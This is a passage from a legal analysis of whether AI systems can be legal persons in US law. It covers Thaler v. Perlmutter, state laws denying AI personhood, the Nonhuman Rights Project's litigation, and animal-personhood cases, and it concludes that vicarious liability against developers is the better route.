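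His other case concerned a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, whose copyright he tried to register with another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as the only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Much of the Act makes sense only for humans, since it measures some copyrights by the author's lifetime and lets widows and children inherit certain rights. The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, or how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI. Late in the case, Thaler argued that he was the author because he built and used the machine, but the court held that he had given up that argument.

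The Supreme Court declined to hear either case. Both cases were about what two statutes meant by "inventor" and "author", though news reports sometimes treat them as rulings against AI personhood. Patent law does not allow a company to be an inventor either, although companies are legal persons. Copyright law does treat an employer as the author of its employees' work, even when the employer is a company.

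The court's remark in *Perlmutter* that machines lack minds and do not intend anything could still hurt the participants. The developer's lawyers would be sure to cite it. But the court was discussing a passage about authors' intentions while interpreting a copyright statute, and it had received no evidence about what any AI system was trying to do.

### State laws against AI personhood

At least four states have passed laws that deny personhood to AI, and legislators elsewhere have introduced similar bills.

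| State | Position in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Reserves personhood for humans and bars it for AI |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Excludes AI from the legal definition of a person |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Forbids courts and other public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person" in the state's code |
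| Oklahoma | The House passed a bill, which did not become law | Would deny AI personhood |
| Ohio | Bill in a House committee | Would deny AI personhood and declare that AI is not conscious |
| Missouri | Bill introduced | Would declare AI non-sentient and bar it from owning property or holding corporate roles |

South Carolina and Washington have also considered bills with the same list of excluded entities as Utah's law. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, as saying AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The Oklahoma House passed his bill 94 to 2 in March, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action after 21 April. In HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), Maynard said he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas on AI.

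He had also said that the bill would stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review. That is a good reason to keep developers liable, but banning AI personhood is an indirect way to do it, because the ban does not itself make a developer responsible for anything. AB 316 directly addresses the defence of blaming the AI.

Utah's law, which bars legal personhood for AI, has the clearest consequences for the participants. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), defines legal personhood as the rights *and obligations* of an individual or any other legal person. A Utah court therefore could not order the trial agent to pay damages, even if the agent had the money. The court could probably still attribute the agent's conduct to the company, because doing so gives the agent no rights or obligations. The ban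 also might not cover a company run by software, since companies are not on the list of things denied personhood.

Tennessee's law is narrower in that it changes a definition and does not expressly address what judges may recognise under the common law. It may be broader in the terms it covers. FastDemocracy summarises the change as affecting the word "person", whereas Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation, also lists "human being", "life" and "natural person". On either account, a plaintiff in Tennessee could hardly argue that an AI system was a person under a state statute on punitive damages.

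The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) sued in January 2025 to have Utah's law struck down, arguing that legislators had violated the separation of powers by dictating legal conclusions to present and future courts. The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that the group had no standing to sue and wanted the court to engage in "policymaking well beyond its judicial function". The case was still pending in June 2026.

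### Could judges confer personhood by themselves?

In a state without such a law, nothing expressly stops a court from recognising a new legal person, and courts have sometimes done so. In 1925 the Privy Council treated a Hindu family's idol as having legal interests of its own and sent the case back so that somebody could represent those interests. Maritime courts have long allowed people to sue a ship, which the court can then sell to pay the claim.

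American judges have been reluctant to go further. New York courts refused to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, and one appeals court reasoned that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held accountable for what they do. An AI system that can read a rule and change its plans to comply might do better on that test, and the participants would be asking the court to impose duties on it in any case. But other courts have considered only the species. Colorado's highest court ruled 6–0 against five elephants because "an elephant is not a person", in the words of Justice Maria Berkenkotter, quoted in ABA Journal's *Animal Law*.

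In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear a similar case about chimpanzees in a zoo. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, writing that the common law can evolve and that the court should explore the question further, as WKAR's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026) reported. The Nonhuman Rights Project has yet to win in any state's highest court.

A judge who wanted to make the trial agent a person would also face practical problems that the animal cases do not raise. Somebody would have to identify the agent among its copies, speak for it in court and decide what happened to its debts if the developer deleted it. Legislatures settle these matters for companies in long statutes. A court could settle some of them in a single case, but it has no general power to make developers give their systems capital or buy them insurance, and without either the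 agent could not pay a judgment against it.

The participants would do better to rely on vicarious liability without making the AI system a legal person. They would then have a defendant with money, and the judge would not have to decide what other rights the system would have as a legal person.
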